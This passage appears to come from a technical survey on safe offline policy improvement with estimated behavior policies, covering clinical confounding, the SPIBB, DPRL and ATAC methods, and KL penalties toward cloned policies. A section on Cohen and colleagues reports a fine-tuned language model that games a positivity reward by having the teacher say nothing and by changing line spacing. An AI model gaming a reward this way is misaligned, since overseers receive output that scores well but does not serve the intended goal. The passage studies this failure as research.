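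The rule also covered only the states it normally reaches. People who design a rule by hand focus on the relevant states, as Simão notes, and a small deviation can lead to a state where nobody knows what the rule would do. SPIBB then has no baseline policy to fall back on. Counting would give every action the same probability there, and a longer log from the same rule would still not contain the state. Deferring to the rule also fails because it doesn't cover the state, whereas a doctor can at least improvise in an unfamiliar case.

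Simão advises engineers to define such rules on the states of the decision process from the start and to collect data with more varied behavior. A plant can do this before it starts logging, but it is too late for a hospital that wants to use its old records.

### When an average over the missing facts is good enough

An estimate can be wrong about how people decide and still be an adequate baseline. Let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the real decision maker takes action a in state s, whatever else the decision depends on. Define an averaged policy by

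π̄(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′)

If the next state and the reward depend only on the recorded state and the action, this policy visits every state-action pair as often as the real decision maker does. How often each state is visited depends on how often the pairs that lead to it are visited. This relationship gives the same equations for both policies, and the equations have only one solution. Both policies therefore have the same return.

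If the ladle positions and the state of the stations determine everything that happens next, the clock does not affect the return. A policy cloned from the average behavior is then a valid baseline, even though it never reproduces the rule. This condition fails in the example with coarse positions, because the state does not show that two ladles launched in quick succession will soon need the same station.

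The same reasoning applies to a log from several doctors. If they differ only in their habits, the averaged policy achieves the same average return as the doctors do as a group. This may not hold if one of them treats the sickest patients and the records omit how sick those patients are.

### Hidden confounding

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded fact that influences both the decision and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Records of women who took it suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a randomized trial, however, researchers had to stop the hormone arm early because heart disease had become dangerously frequent, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

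Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside but do not record it. They give a high dose of a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and a low dose to everyone else.

| | Survival with high dose | Survival with low dose | Survival under the doctors' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
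| Severe cases | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Mild cases | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| All patients, if all got this dose | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Patients who got this dose in the log | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Giving everyone the high dose would save more patients than giving everyone the low dose. In the log, the low dose looks far better because mostly mild cases received it. This affects each method in its own way, even with unlimited data:

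- The clone gives each dose with probability 0.5, which is exactly the logged frequency. Its real survival rate is 0.675, a loss of 0.045 compared with the doctors.
- SPIBB treats both doses as well observed and always chooses the low one. It expects a survival rate of 0.80 and gets 0.65.
- Decision Points RL (DPRL) does not defer here. The low dose has plenty of observations and an average of 0.80, above the state's average of 0.72, so DPRL recommends it every time and also gets 0.65.

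DPRL's safety proof assumes that a logged return is a fair sample of what the action would do for the next patient in that state. That assumption fails here, but the confounder does no harm in states where DPRL defers, because the doctor still makes the decision after seeing the patient.

No policy that acts on the records alone can match the doctors in this example. The best one always gives the high dose and reaches 0.70. Meeting a safety criterion with a slack below 0.02 therefore requires either recording severity or leaving some decisions to someone who can see it.

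### The sepsis experiment

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applied safe policy improvement to real intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for a given patient are uncertain.

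The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and covered 20,954 patients in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm reduced 48 measurements to 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. A second reward subtracted 10 for every rare treatment, defined as a state-action pair that occurred fewer than 10 times in the training data.

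The method assumes a known baseline. Satija and colleagues mention in a footnote that an estimate can replace it, citing the 2020 theorem, but do not say how they estimated the clinicians' policy. For a table of this size, counting would be the obvious method. The clinicians' most common action in a state occurred 138 times on average and made up about half of the decisions there, so sampling error in the common actions should be small. The clustering is a bigger concern. Doctors saw the patient and the individual measurements, but the estimated policy depends only on the cluster, so even a fact the hospital recorded can become a hidden confounder.

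They tested two constrained methods. S-OPT uses Soft-SPIBB's budget and also requires that, in every state, the new actions be at least as good on average as the clinicians' for both rewards, according to the estimated model. H-OPT applies an importance-sampling test to candidate policies for each reward. They compared these with an unconstrained method that maximized the weighted sum of the rewards. The table gives estimated returns on held-out patients, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

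| Goal | Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Survival only | Unconstrained | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Survival only | S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Survival only | H-OPT | 65.95 | 13.37 |
| Both rewards equally | Unconstrained | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Both rewards equally | S-OPT | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Both rewards equally | H-OPT | 86.37 | 2.58 |

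Both constrained methods satisfied both constraints for every choice of goal in the study. The unconstrained method doubled the penalty for rare treatments when it optimized for survival alone. It recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians most often give none, compared with 93 for S-OPT with both rewards.

The size of the estimated gains is hard to believe. In this cohort 13.8% of patients died, which corresponds to an average return of 72.4 before discounting. The clinicians' return is 64.78, so discounting removes about a tenth. If every patient survived and stays were equally long, the return would be about 89, which is less than the 97.68 estimated for the unconstrained policy. S-OPT's 86.77 would require a death rate of about 1.5%. Only the cautious results are plausible as they stand, such as 66.11, which corresponds to a death rate of 13.0%.

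Satija and colleagues warn that these estimates are only a proxy and that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care. For S-OPT, they set the failure probability δ to 1 and tuned only the budget, so the theorem gives no safety guarantee for these results. With a larger budget of 0.1 and survival as the only goal, their two evaluation methods gave conflicting results on whether the policy satisfied the limit on rare treatments.

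### The hypotension experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on intensive-care patients with hypotension, or low blood pressure. They selected patients with at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. The combinations of four fluid levels and four vasopressor levels gave 16 actions. They used 500 trajectories for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each trajectory had about 58 decisions.

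The state combined 11 measurements with 18 further features. Some of the 18 recorded recent doses, and others recorded whether anyone had ever ordered a certain test, such as lactate. Ordering a test partly reflects what the doctor suspects, so these test features can capture part of a confounder that would otherwise be hidden. A weighted distance determined which states counted as similar, with weights from earlier work on the same task.

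With a threshold of 50 neighbors, DPRL deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method whose estimated value was higher than the clinicians'; the values for SPIBB, conservative Q-learning and pessimistic Q-iteration were lower. The paper plots these values but does not list the numbers. The neighbor count included several steps from the same patient, so 50 neighbors could come from far fewer than 50 patients.

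To evaluate the policies, Sharma and colleagues cloned the clinicians' policy with ExtraTrees, an ensemble of randomized decision trees, and combined the clone with a learned value function in a doubly robust estimate. They expect both the clone and the value function to be imperfect in parts of the state space.

This kind of test may favor DPRL. Where DPRL defers to the doctor, the evaluation has to use a clone of the doctor instead. If the same clone supplies the denominator of the importance weight, the ratio at those decisions is exactly 1, and only about three decisions per patient contribute other ratios. If the clone's probabilities are 5% too low at every step, the weight is 17% too large over three decisions, but it could be nearly 20 times too large for a policy that changes all 58. The doubly robust estimate reduces the effect of such errors, but some of the gap between DPRL and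 the other methods may come from the evaluation.

### Testing a policy with the clone that trained it

An evaluation becomes circular when the same estimated baseline is used both to construct the new policy and as the denominator of the importance weights that test it. In the extreme case, the new policy is a copy of the estimated baseline, or clone. Every importance weight is then 1, and the estimated return equals the average logged return, however the clone would perform. In the dosing example, the test would give the clone the doctors' survival rate of 0.72 instead of 0.675. In the helicopter experiment with small datasets, it would have given the neural clone a return of 2.27 instead of 1.47.

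In the sepsis results, for example, S-OPT with a budget of zero outputs its estimate of the clinicians' policy. The estimated return of that policy is 64.78, the same as the clinicians', but this match does not show how well the policy imitates them.

SPIBB copies its baseline wherever data are scarce, so the test cannot detect cloning errors in the states where they are most likely. The test does respond where the policy departs from the clone, but a hidden confounder can bias the test's result in the same direction as it biased training. In the dosing example, importance sampling estimates the low dose's survival rate as 0.5 · 0.80 / 0.5 = 0.80, the same wrong number that led SPIBB to choose that dose.

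Splitting the patients into training and test groups does not solve this problem, because the doctors treated both groups the same way. Fitting a second clone on the test patients would expose some sampling errors but converge to the same average. A randomized trial avoids the problem because it assigns treatment by chance. A silent trial can show how often doctors disagree with a policy, but not what would have happened to the patients if doctors had followed it.

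### Recent claims of improvement over doctors

Several clinical studies report that a learned policy would outperform doctors, and most of these estimates depend on a model of what the doctors do. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reviews three widely cited studies that claim gains of 10–32%. According to the review, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) on sepsis and Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) on coronary artery disease used weighted importance sampling, which requires estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each action. Choi and colleagues (2024), also on sepsis, used matching, which compares similar patients.

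Rhee's own study used 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry and six combinations of drugs. Importance sampling was useless there because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the new policy's value function from the log and does not divide by the doctors' action probabilities.

The first estimate showed a small gain over the doctors (0.0069, p = 0.048), and using a reward that penalized early deterioration raised it to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). For comparison, one point on the seven-level disability scale was worth 0.167. When Rhee subtracted the part of the rewards that a model could predict from each patient's condition at admission, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). Rhee concludes that the reward had reflected how sick patients were, and that this had shown up in the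 evaluation as a benefit of treatment.

That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a prediction made at admission changes every policy's return by the same amount, so an exact evaluation would find the same difference between two policies with or without the subtraction. Either the evaluation was too imprecise for effects this small, or the prediction model, which used 743 admission features, captured severity of illness that the state's 421 features did not. The second possibility would be confounding, as in the dosing example, and either one undermines the original gain.

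Other researchers build the new policy directly from the clone. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits an interpretable model of the doctors' choices and recommends one of the treatments they most often choose in each state, optionally taking outcomes into account. On average, the resulting policies had higher estimated values than current practice for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Staying close to common treatments keeps the importance weights moderate. But if the same model supplies the denominators of those weights, the test will miss some of the model's errors, and a common treatment can look good because doctors give it to healthier patients.

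*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains a language model on clinicians' actions. The model assigns an exact probability to each of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It proposes candidates, and a separately trained critic selects among them by estimated long-term value. The exact probabilities make the new policy easy to evaluate, but the evaluation still relies on an estimate of the clinicians' probabilities.

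### A guarantee over a range of possible action probabilities

Kallus and Zhou assume a limit on how far the true action probabilities can be from those that can be estimated from the data, and they require an improvement for every possibility within that limit. Their method covers one-step decisions, such as choosing a single treatment.

They distinguish between two probabilities. The nominal probability ẽ is the share of patients with the same recorded state who receive a treatment, and a clone can estimate it. The true probability e also depends on how the patient would respond to that treatment, which nobody can estimate from the log. The user chooses a number Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that the odds of treatment differ by at most this factor:

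1/Γ ≤ [ e/(1−e) ] / [ ẽ/(1−ẽ) ] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. For a given Γ, each patient's importance weight 1/e must lie between 1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ·(1/ẽ − 1). For example, if ẽ = 0.5 and Γ = 2.5, the nominal weight 1/ẽ is 2 and the range is 1.4 to 3.5. The algorithm searches for the policy that improves most on a baseline when the weights take their worst values in these ranges.

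In the dosing example, suppose the guideline prescribes the high dose and a hospital is considering switching everyone to the low dose. The worst case gives as much weight as possible to patients who died on the low dose and to those who survived on the high dose.

| Γ | Lowest survival, low dose | Highest survival, high dose | Worst-case gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.16 |
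| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | −0.20 |

The real effect of switching is −0.05, and Γ = 2.5 is the smallest value that includes the true weights. The method keeps the guideline at Γ = 2.5, but at Γ = 1.2 it approves the harmful switch and reports a safety margin of 0.09. The right value cannot be determined from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones, for instance by asking whether it could change the odds of treatment as much as age does.

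The theorem assumes that the true weights lie within the ranges, outcomes are bounded, the set of candidate policies is limited, and every treatment has a minimum true probability. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true loss relative to the baseline exceeds the computed worst case by at most a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. If the candidates include the baseline, the computed worst case is never a loss. So, with the same probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most the shrinking term, and it is better if its worst-case gain exceeds that term.

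Estimating the nominal probabilities adds a separate slack of at most

4B·(Γ + 1/Γ) · (average of |1/ê − 1/ẽ| over the patients)

where ê is the estimate for the treatment each patient received and B limits the size of the outcomes. This slack disappears as the clone improves, but the width of the weight ranges does not. The bound is loose. If the clone in the dosing example gives the low dose a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.5, it allows a slack of 0.46 for Γ = 2.5, although the worst-case gain changes by less than 0.002.

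The baseline in this guarantee is a fixed policy that depends only on the recorded state, such as a guideline, so it cannot be the doctors' actual policy if they also responded to unrecorded severity. A user could still compare a policy's lowest possible survival rate with the doctors' logged average. For the low dose at Γ = 2.5, the lowest possible rate is 0.62 and the doctors' average is 0.72, so the low-dose policy fails this test as well.

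Kallus and Zhou also tried the method on the hormone therapy data, with partly simulated outcomes. They trained policies on the observational records and evaluated them on the randomized trial, so the test was not circular. With realistic confounding, ordinary policy learning caused harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline.

Later work refines the one-step method. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports that only its own estimator remained robust as confounding grew in simulations, while Kallus and Zhou's did not. The method in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also maximizes the worst-case gain over a given baseline.

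The weight ranges would become very wide over long treatments. If Γ = 2.5 applied separately to each of 20 decisions with nominal probabilities of 0.5, the largest and smallest possible weights of a run would differ by a factor of about 90 million. A guarantee based on such wide ranges would allow almost no change to what the doctors already do.

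## Penalties that keep a policy close to a neural clone

SPIBB's count threshold works when the log contains the same state-action pairs many times. With large state spaces and neural networks, researchers usually replace the threshold with a penalty for moving away from the logged behavior. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) describes this as a common strategy. The most widely used penalty measures the policy's distance from a clone of the behavior policy.

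### The KL penalty and the cost of a 1% error

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a state s is

KL(π‖π̂_b) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π̂_b(a|s) )

It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when the new policy takes an action to which the clone gives a probability of zero. The new policy maximizes its return minus λ times the divergence at every step, where the user chooses the weight λ. For finite action sets, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, derive the solution:

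π(a|s) is proportional to π̂_b(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/λ )

Q(s,a) is the action's estimated value minus later penalties. The clone's probability is a factor, so an action with probability zero under the clone keeps probability zero, however high its estimated value.

Suppose the behavior policy always takes action 1 in some state, and the clone wrongly gives action 2 a probability of 1%. The table shows how often the new policy takes action 2 when λ = 0.1 and returns lie between 0 and 1.

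| Estimated advantage of action 2 over action 1 | Penalty toward the true policy | Penalty toward the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.46 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 97% |

A policy that always takes action 2 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the clone and an infinite divergence from the true policy. The data contain no examples of action 2, so they cannot correct an estimated advantage of 0.80. SPIBB with the same clone would treat action 2 as uncertain and take it 1% of the time, whatever its estimated value. The KL penalty has no such limit because it does not depend on how much data supports the clone's probability.

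Cloning barely penalizes a 1% error, because 100 logged decisions are 37% as likely under a clone with that error as under the exact behavior policy.

The cloning loss and the penalty measure divergence in opposite directions. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that when the expert is unknown, demonstrations are enough to calculate the divergence from the expert to the new policy, but the divergence from the new policy to the expert requires the expert's probabilities. The safer penalty uses the second divergence, so it needs a clone to estimate those probabilities. Fitting the clone, however, controls only the divergence from the expert to the clone.

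Even an accurate penalty gives a weak guarantee on the return. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 limits the total variation distance in a state to 0.1. With γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, the performance difference lemma then allows a loss of up to 2, although returns can't differ by more than 1. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 requires a divergence of at most 0.00005 in every state. This loss is relative to the clone, so the cloning gap must be added to get the loss relative to the behavior policy.

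### Safe-Support Q-learning

Lim and colleagues add a 1% error of this kind on purpose. Their method learns from a behavior policy that stays within a set of safe states, and uses the KL penalty to keep the new policy there too. To avoid infinite penalties, they mix the behavior policy with uniformly random actions:

π̃_b(a|s) = (1−η) · π_b(a|s) + η/|A|

With four actions and η = 0.04, every action the behavior policy never takes gets a probability of 1%. Lim and colleagues argue that this does not affect safety, because the unmixed policy collects the data. That argument applies to training but not to the final policy, whose formula contains the mixed probabilities.

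The experiments used FrozenLake, a small grid with holes, and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and pole angles beyond 9 degrees count as unsafe. The behavior policy was a hand-designed controller in some settings and a clone learned from a dataset of the controller's safe runs in others. Most CartPole settings gave stable learning and accurate value estimates. In two settings that were more restrictive, and appear to combine continuous actions with a cloned policy, returns were low and the value estimates no longer matched them. The policy looked safe but was too conservative, and some competing methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data.

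Lim and colleagues attribute the result to imperfect estimation of the behavior policy. This is plausible, but switching from the controller to the dataset also stops the learner from collecting new data, so the narrow range of logged actions could explain the result too. Training on the same dataset with the controller's actual action probabilities would separate the two causes.

### When the clone's variance collapses

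With continuous actions, the clone is often a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the variance of such clones shrinks toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, where it should grow. The maximum likelihood loss is computed only on the logged states, so nothing in it keeps the variance up elsewhere.

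The penalty then becomes strongest where the clone is least reliable. For two normal distributions with means μ and μ₀, the divergence contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where σ₀² is the clone's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 for a variance of 0.01 and 125 for a variance of 0.001. Its gradient also grows as 1/σ₀², so training can become unstable. A policy that drifts into an unfamiliar state must copy whatever action the clone happens to predict there, which adds to the compounding errors of cloning.

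Rudner and colleagues tested this by fixing a clone's mean actions, which achieved 60% of optimal performance, and lowering only its variance from 0.01 to 0.001. At the smaller values, penalties and gradients exploded, and returns fell or stopped improving. Still smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

A lower limit of about 0.01 on the variance keeps the divergence finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward bad predictions. Neither adding an entropy term to the cloning loss nor averaging several networks prevented the collapse.

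The fix that worked replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a nonparametric model that predicts by comparing a new state with the logged ones. Its variance rises as the new state becomes less similar to them. At a variance of 1, the term in the example drops from 12.5 to 0.125, so the policy can depart from the prediction with little penalty.

Rudner and colleagues gave every method the same mean actions on a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door. Those actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process variance, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On a running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 demonstrations. The Gaussian process takes more computation, and with 15,000 logged steps, a round of training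 took 47 seconds instead of 12.

In these experiments, the agent kept practicing after it had learned from the demonstrations, so it could discover that an unfamiliar action was bad. An agent that learns only from a fixed log can't discover this. The repair makes sense for exploration, but in safe policy improvement it replaces one failure with another, because a large variance in unfamiliar states removes the penalty where no data support the value estimates.

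### Why a good predictive model may not restrain a strong optimizer

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes that other failure. It considers a trusted policy, such as the behavior of a group of people, and a Bayesian model that predicts it. The model holds many candidate policies, weights each by how well it has predicted the actions so far, and averages their predictions. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to maximize reward and penalize its divergence from an earlier version that only predicts human text.

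They start from the fact that the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The new policy and the trusted policy can each be close to the clone while the divergence from the new policy to the trusted one is infinite, as in the 1% example.

The main theorem uses an idealized model that includes every computable policy and halves a policy's weight for each extra bit in its program.

1. Take any event that has never happened in the data, such as a new kind of emergency.
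2. For each candidate policy, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and afterwards pursues a nearly maximal reward.
3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. This covers a description of the event, a description of the reward and a search for a good policy, so Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple.
4. Because the event has never happened, each twin has predicted the data exactly as well as the original. The data therefore cannot lower its weight relative to the original's.
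5. After the event, the twins together still have a share of at least 2^(−Δ) in the model's predictions. A new policy that behaves like them pays at most about Δ bits of divergence.

The policy incurs this divergence once for the whole remaining run. If Δ is 100 bits, the total is about 69 nats, or an average of 0.007 nats per step over 10,000 steps. A penalty that looks strict at each step may therefore allow a complete change of behavior, whether or not the trusted people would ever act that way.

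More data helps very little. The limit depends on the data only through the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

High reward is a danger in this argument because the reward is assumed to be imperfect, so the policies with the highest scores are often bad. In safe policy improvement, the reward is usually taken as given, but errors in the estimated values have the same effect.

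Replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse. Under a limit on that distance, the only actions that gain probability are those with the highest estimated value, even if the trusted policy is known exactly and never takes them. (Soft-SPIBB's budget resembles total variation, but charges more for changes to rarely logged actions.)

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a copy that wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. The copy received more reward when a separate program rated the student's reply as more positive. A hard limit kept the copy's divergence from the original model to at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

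The teacher learned to say nothing, because silence usually led to an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The fine-tuned model used most of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. Continuing it then added almost no KL divergence, because a model that predicts text assigns high probability to a repeated pattern continuing. With a budget of 20 nats, the fine-tuned model also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies.

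Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original teacher over the fine-tuned one in 85% of cases with a budget of 10 nats and in 89% with 20. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same total budget. The frequency of empty lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

A budget of 10 nats lets fine-tuning guarantee any outcome that the original model would produce once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,026 real conversations. If they are right, the fine-tuned policy is farther from real human behavior than from the original model of that behavior.

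That last step is a judgment, since nobody knows the true probabilities. The experiment also does not confirm the theorem's assumption that nearly optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. A more direct test would use one language model as the trusted policy, train a clone on its text, and measure how far the fine-tuned policy moves from each.

### Counting only the probability that all plausible models agree on

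Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the penalty but changes the clone. The new clone gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate policy gives it, rather than averaging the candidates.

For the four-action state used throughout, suppose two candidates remain plausible.

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
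| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, and the cautious clone defers to the original decision maker with the remaining probability of 0.10. Any policy that takes action 4 now has an infinite penalty, because one plausible candidate gives that action zero probability.

If the true policy is among the plausible candidates, the cautious clone never gives an action more probability than the true policy does. The new policy's divergence from the clone is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the true policy. Any limit on divergence that holds for the clone also holds for the true policy, which ordinary cloning does not guarantee.

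A candidate stays plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all candidates ranked at or above it. If α is below δ times the true policy's initial weight, the true policy stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. That initial weight is unknown. If it were one in a million, δ = 0.05 would require α below 0.00000005, so the set would keep many unlikely candidates and the clone would often have to ask for help. An earlier result shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, which limits requests in the long run.

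Like Decision Points RL, the method needs the original decision maker to be available. It limits how far the new policy moves, but not how much return it may lose. It is also only theoretical, because computing the idealized clone is impossible in practice. A group of neural networks might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

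Published replies to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* are few and informal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another doubts that imitation is more limited than reward, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior as well. The response was that rewards extend further, because a person can reward a cure for malaria without being able to recognize the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may limit superhuman performance. The objection matters less for safe policy improvement, which only has to match the existing policy.

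Another comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that cause a classifier to fail. It suggests applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to single tokens, so that the result has to look normal at every scale, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

### Moving the caution from the policy to the values

A penalty on the policy is necessary only if the optimizer can exploit errors in the estimated values or rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model for language models to give low scores where it might be wrong. Training with the KL penalty gave much better results than training without it when the reward model was ordinary, but training without the penalty did better when the reward model was pessimistic.

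According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic method that learns from logged decisions can compete with any policy whose states and actions the log covers well. The behavior policy produced the log, so the log covers it.

Some methods apply such a penalty without training a separate clone. TD3+BC, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, penalizes the squared distance between the new policy's action and the logged action. Choi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalizing distance from the average logged action in each state. The average therefore acts as an implicit clone, but it can represent the behavior policy poorly. If half the doctors give 0 mg of a drug and half give 10 mg, the penalty pulls the policy toward 5 mg, a dose none of them gave.

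The weight of such a penalty is also hard to choose. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, the average score of TD3+BC fell from 66.6 with a strong penalty to 41.9 with a medium one and 19.3 with a weak one, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Choi and colleagues trained a chain of four policies, each anchored to the one before it, and raised the medium result to 79.9. These averages come from only four training runs per setting, so they give little information about rare failures.

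### Improvement over an unknown policy: ATAC

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim improvement over an unknown behavior policy with no clone at all. Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between the new policy π and a critic, a function f that estimates the values of actions. Both use the quantity

L(π, f) = average over the log of [ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ]

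where f(s,π) is the estimated value of the new policy's choice in state s and f(s,a) that of the logged action. The critic minimizes L plus β times its Bellman error, a measure of how badly f fits the logged rewards and transitions. The policy maximizes L against this critic. The behavior policy enters only through its logged actions, so nobody has to estimate its probabilities.

The proof for unlimited data takes three steps.

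1. If f is the new policy's true value function, then L is exactly (1−γ) times its gain over the behavior policy. This is the performance difference lemma again.
2. The true value function has a Bellman error of zero, so the critic could choose it. The critic's actual choice can only make L smaller, which makes L a lower limit on the gain.
3. A policy that copies the behavior policy has L = 0 for every f. The policy with the highest L therefore has L of at least zero, and by step 2 it is no worse than the behavior policy.

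Suppose a single state has three actions. In the log, action 1 appears 80% of the time with reward 0.5, action 2 appears 20% of the time with reward 0.6, and action 3 never appears. The average logged reward is 0.52. If the critic fits the data, always taking action 2 has L = 0.08. The critic's value for action 3 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the critic sets it to 0, so always taking action 3 has L = −0.52. ATAC therefore picks action 2. A clone that wrongly gave action 3 a probability of 1% would not change this result.

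The argument holds for any β ≥ 0. With finite data, the loss relative to the behavior policy is at most of order

V_max/(1−γ) · √(d/N) + β·V_max²·d/((1−γ)·N)

plus an optimization error. N is the number of logged transitions, and d measures the size of the sets from which the algorithm chooses its policy and critic. For finite sets, d is the logarithm of the number of policy-critic pairs divided by δ. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, d = 100 and a constant factor of 1, the first term falls to 0.1 at four million transitions.

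The size of the policy set appears in this bound much as it does in the bounds for cloning, so the estimation problem remains even without a clone. At β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards, and ATAC imitates the logged behavior.

### What the claim assumes, and the tests on human data

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The set of critics contains the true value function of every policy that the algorithm might choose.
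- The set of policies contains the behavior policy.
- The logged transitions are independent samples from the behavior policy's discounted visits, whereas real logs consist of whole trajectories.
- The optimizer has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall against any fixed policy in the set vanishes over many rounds. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient optimizer only for linear critics with a matching class of policies. Their neural version uses a standard training method without this guarantee.

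*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) discusses the same condition for imitation learning and calls it impractical to assume that the learner's policy set includes the expert's policy.

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. The table shows some of their results, each the median of ten training runs.

| Task and source of the log | Behavior policy | ATAC |
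|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.2 | 85.6 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 89.6 |
| Pen, expert policy | 105.7 | 136.2 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 |
| Door, human | 28.6 | 2.5 |
| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 |

When software generated the data, ATAC often outperformed the behavior policy by a wide margin. On Hopper it stayed above the behavior policy as β varied from 0.01 to 10. The behavior policy is really unknown when the data come from people, or partly from clones of people. On all eight datasets of this kind, ATAC did worse than the behavior policy even with a well-chosen β, as did every other offline method in the comparison.

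Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy set did not contain the human policy, because people may act on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that averages over the missing history can have the same return, as the steel plant example showed, and the theorem would then need only this average to be in the set. A neural policy may still be unable to represent the average, for example if people use two distinct grips and the network can output only a single-peaked distribution. Imperfect optimization is another possible cause, and the paper does not separate these causes.

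The failure also undermines Cheng and colleagues' advice for tuning β. They recommend starting at β = 0, testing the policy in the real system, and raising β until performance drops, because they argue that this never deploys a policy much worse than the old one. If the assumptions fail in the way they may have on the human data, even the first test could be dangerous.

A successor, ARMOR, replaces the critic with a learned model of the environment and is guaranteed to perform no worse than any reference policy the user supplies. *ARMOR* (2022) points out that the policy of interest often differs from the one that collected the data. But the algorithm needs the reference policy as an input. In an experiment in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reference is a clone fitted to an expert's data, so the guarantee applies to the clone, and there is still a gap between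 the clone and the expert's policy.
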